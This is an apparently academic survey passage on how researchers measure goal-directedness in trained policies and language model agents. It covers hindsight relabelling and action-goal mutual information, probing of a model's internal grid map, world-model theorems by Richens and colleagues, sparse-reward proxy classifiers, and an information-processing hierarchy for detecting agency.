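Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, found that hindsight relabelling, a common training method, can produce policies that receive a goal but hardly use it. The method takes a recording of a robot's behaviour and treats a state the robot reached later as though it had been the goal all along. The training horizon is how far ahead these states lie.

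Zhou and colleagues analyse the method using the mutual information between action and goal, given the current state:

$$I(A; G \mid S) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(a \mid s, g) - \log p(a \mid s)\big].$$

This is how much better we can predict an action by knowing the goal as well as the state. The baseline is what the robot usually does in that state, which is harder to beat than the uniform guess used by MEG. Suppose a mouse always goes right, and the experimenters tell it to go right in 90% of trials. Its MEG for following instructions is 0.368, as in the example of the always-right policy, but its mutual information is zero because it does the same thing whatever the instruction. (The measure has a blind spot of its own, since it is also zero for an obedient mouse that only ever receives one instruction.)

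Zhou and colleagues prove that this information can only stay the same or fall as the training goals get more distant. For example, if a robot is recorded placing three cubes in a random order, the position of the cubes after the first placement shows which cube it picked up first, which is $\ln 3 = 1.10$ nats of information. The final arrangement shows nothing about the first move, because all six orders lead to it. A network trained to predict the first move therefore can't improve its predictions by using a goal that far ahead.

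Reinforcement learning can make up for some of this, because it also estimates how valuable each action is for each goal. Zhou and colleagues compare the policy that training aims for with one that ignores the goal, and prove that the average squared distance between them is at most

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\Delta_Q^2]}{8\alpha^2} + I(A; G \mid S).$$

$\Delta_Q$ is the gap between the highest and lowest estimated value of an action, and a smaller $\alpha$ gives these estimates more influence. When the goal is distant, a single action usually changes the discounted reward little, so the first term shrinks as well.

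To test whether poor results on long tasks were due only to the tasks being hard, Zhou and colleagues varied the horizon used in training and kept the test the same. A planner with perfect knowledge gave each policy a series of nearby goals at a fixed distance. As the training horizon grew, policies trained by imitation became much worse at reaching even these nearby goals, while policies trained by reinforcement learning declined less. Mixing unrelated states into the training goals also made both kinds of policy worse.

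They then compared how much small changes in the goal and in the state alter a policy's action. The goal's share of the total effect fell as the training horizon grew, at every distance from the goal. This measure is local, so it doesn't estimate the mutual information. A policy's action might stay the same when the goal shifts slightly but change when the goal is completely different.

To test whether sensitivity affects performance, researchers trained long-horizon policies to respond to changes in the state as a short-horizon policy does. This also made the policies more sensitive to the goal. Success rose from 40% to 57% on tasks with two cubes and from 4% to 30% on tasks with three. When a policy trained with three cubes had to move only one of them, success rose from 18% to 74%.

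Giving a network a goal as input doesn't guarantee goal-directed behaviour. Two networks with the same inputs and similar training can depend on the supplied goal to very different degrees, and a test of goal pursuit will miss this difference if most of its goals call for the same action.

### A map inside the model

Researchers can also look for a goal inside a network. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* does this with probes, small classifiers trained to extract information from a network's activations, the numbers its layers compute. The probe took the activations and the coordinates of a square as input and predicted whether the square held the model, the goal, a wall or nothing.

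A probe with a hidden layer classified 75.7% of squares correctly on 11 by 11 grids, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The decoded maps blur the goal and the model over several squares around their true positions, and they show walls less reliably. Even on the largest grids, the best single guess for each position was off by less than two squares on average. Overall accuracy fell from 75% before the model reasoned about its move to 60% afterwards.

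The researchers treat these maps as the model's beliefs and test whether they explain its mistakes. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. This test would be a good way to separate ability from pursuit, because a system may pursue a goal while being wrong about where the goal is. But the figure needs a baseline. About half of all moves on an open floor are good, so even an unrelated map would match many mistakes by luck.

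In the same data, the model's supposed beliefs predicted its moves less well than the facts did. Averaged over grid sizes, 82.5% of its moves were optimal on the decoded map, compared with about 87% on the real grid. The researchers attribute this to choosing a single position each for the goal and the model when the map is blurred. When they allowed up to ten candidate positions for each, the decoded maps did better than the real grid. However, if a move counts as right whenever it suits any of the candidates, adding candidates can only raise the score, and with enough of them almost any move would fit, which is the redescription problem applied to beliefs instead of goals.

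They also trained a decoder to extract the model's next ten moves at once. It identified the next move correctly 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterwards. Before reasoning, it got all of the first five moves right 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would do so 0.1% of the time, but a decoder that knew only the general direction would also beat random guessing, because routes contain straight stretches.

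The main gap is that finding information in the model does not show that the model uses it. In preliminary experiments, the researchers replaced activations with those from a grid where the goal or the model had moved. Replacing them in a single layer, at the text positions the probes had used, did not change the model's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced activations in every layer at once, either at the symbols for the grid or just before the answer. The model can read the grid in its prompt at any time, so it may not need the map that the probes found.

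### What success in many situations implies

Two theorems show that a sufficiently capable policy must contain information about how its environment works, whether or not anyone has found that information with a probe.

The idea behind them is easy to see with a mouse that chooses left or right without seeing the cheese. The cheese is on the right with probability $q$, which the mouse has learned and an observer doesn't know. The observer announces that with probability $m$ someone will put the cheese on the left, whatever its usual place. Going right then succeeds with probability $(1-m)q$, and going left is better once $m$ is large enough. The two options are equally good when

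$$q = \frac{1}{2(1-m)}.$$

If the mouse always makes the better choice and switches from right to left at $m = 4/9$, then $q$ must be 0.9. Its choices across many announcements therefore reveal $q$, and a mouse without that information would switch at the wrong value of $m$.

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a general version in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. An agent whose regret stays low under a wide range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of the variables that affect its utility. For an optimal agent, the model is exact. The proof assumes that the agent adjusts its policy to each change, that the changes include mixtures of interventions like the one above, and that no single decision is best in every environment. It also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't influence the other variables that affect its utility, which rules out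 most multi-step tasks.

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens and colleagues (2025) consider tasks with several steps. They show how to recover an environment's transition probabilities from the policy of an agent that can achieve many different sequences of goals almost as reliably as possible. For instance, an observer might have a mouse on ice choose between keeping its footing more than $k$ times in 100 attempts and keeping it at most $k$ times. A mouse that keeps its footing 75% of the time should switch from the first task to the second when $k$ is about 75. The recovered probabilities are more accurate if the agent fails less often and can handle longer sequences. The theorem assumes a finite environment with fixed rules, in which the agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other. It does not cover agents that only pursue immediate results.

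These assumptions are demanding. GPT-OSS-20B saw the full state and faced fixed rules, but a third of its moves in full mazes were wrong, and the guarantee is weak for a policy that fails that often. The theorems also don't show where in a network the information is, or whether the network uses it to plan. A huge table with the right answer for every case would satisfy them too. They don't identify a goal either, because someone supplies the goals or fixes the utility function in advance. A system can have a detailed model of its subject without pursuing any goal, as a weather simulator does.

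### Classifiers that depend on their labels

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* tries to detect goal-directedness in a network's activations. A classifier for this needs labelled examples, but nobody has a set of networks known to have goals. Xu and Rivera therefore use sparse rewards as a proxy, counting policies trained on them as more goal-directed, because a good policy has to look further ahead when only a few states earn a reward than when every state does.

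To apply this to a language model, they fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7B on mathematical problems. The "dense" version learned from every token (a word or part of a word) in each text, and the "sparse" versions learned from only one or ten random tokens. They trained a classifier on activations from models fine-tuned on one set of problems and tested it on models fine-tuned on another. The classifier ranked the one-token models as the sparsest, then the ten-token models, then the dense ones.

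The classifier had therefore learned something that carries over between datasets, but there is little reason to think it was goal-directedness. A model that learns from one random token per text is still learning to predict text, and doesn't obviously look further ahead. It also gets much less information from each text, which could be enough to make it recognisable. The classifier can detect goals only if sparse training produces them. Rajcic and Søgaard add that without exact criteria for goal-directedness, researchers can't properly check whether such a classifier generalises to new cases.

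In one test, Xu and Rivera trained classifiers on policies for a simulated taxi, then altered 70 to 80 of a policy's actions at random so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The classifiers rated the damaged policies about as goal-directed as the originals. Xu and Rivera suggest that the classifiers were measuring something else, such as how often a policy stays where it is, and describe these experiments as inconclusive.

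Researchers might get better labels by changing the consequences of actions and measuring how a set of networks responds. They could then train a classifier to predict those responses from the networks' activations. The classifier would still rely on an idea of what a goal is, but researchers could test that idea separately.

### Rules that change themselves

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* proposes a test that doesn't require anyone to specify a goal. It sorts systems by how they turn an input $I$ into an output $R$. A Class I system reacts directly and has no memory, like a simple thermostat. A Class II system may have a memory, but it transforms its inputs by a fixed rule $\mathcal{T}$. In a Class III system, the rule itself changes in response to what the system has done:

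$$R_t = \mathcal{T}_t[I_t] + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \mathcal{T}_{t+1} = \mathcal{G}(\mathcal{T}_t, R_t),$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is noise. The proposal is that only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them are.

The paper demonstrates the classes in simulations of a thermostat and two memristors, electronic components whose resistance depends on the voltages they have received. The ordinary memristor is in Class II. Its response depends on the past, but always in the same way, so its sensitivity to a signal that steadily speeds up settles at a constant level. The paper places the other memristor in Class III. This one gradually adjusts the strength and baseline of its own input, and its sensitivity keeps changing.

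Among trained networks, the condition gives a clear answer only for the simplest case, a frozen feedforward network. Such a network applies a fixed rule, so under the condition it can't be an agent, however well it plans. The planner among the four small policies is harder to classify because a message updates its model of where each command leads, and we can describe that update as a change in either its memory or its rule.

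The adaptive memristor raises the same difficulty. Its strength and baseline change according to fixed equations, so we could count both as part of its memory and put it in Class II with the ordinary memristor. The paper puts recurrent neural networks, which carry information from one step to the next, in Class III. But when its parameters are frozen, such a network has a changing state and a fixed rule, like the ordinary memristor. A frozen language model's parameters also stay the same, while the text in its context changes how it responds to the next message.

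In a footnote, the paper rejects the view of Abel and colleagues that agency depends on a frame of reference, because agency would then not be an objective feature of a system. But to apply the paper's own test, someone must decide which changing quantities belong to a system's memory and which to its rule.
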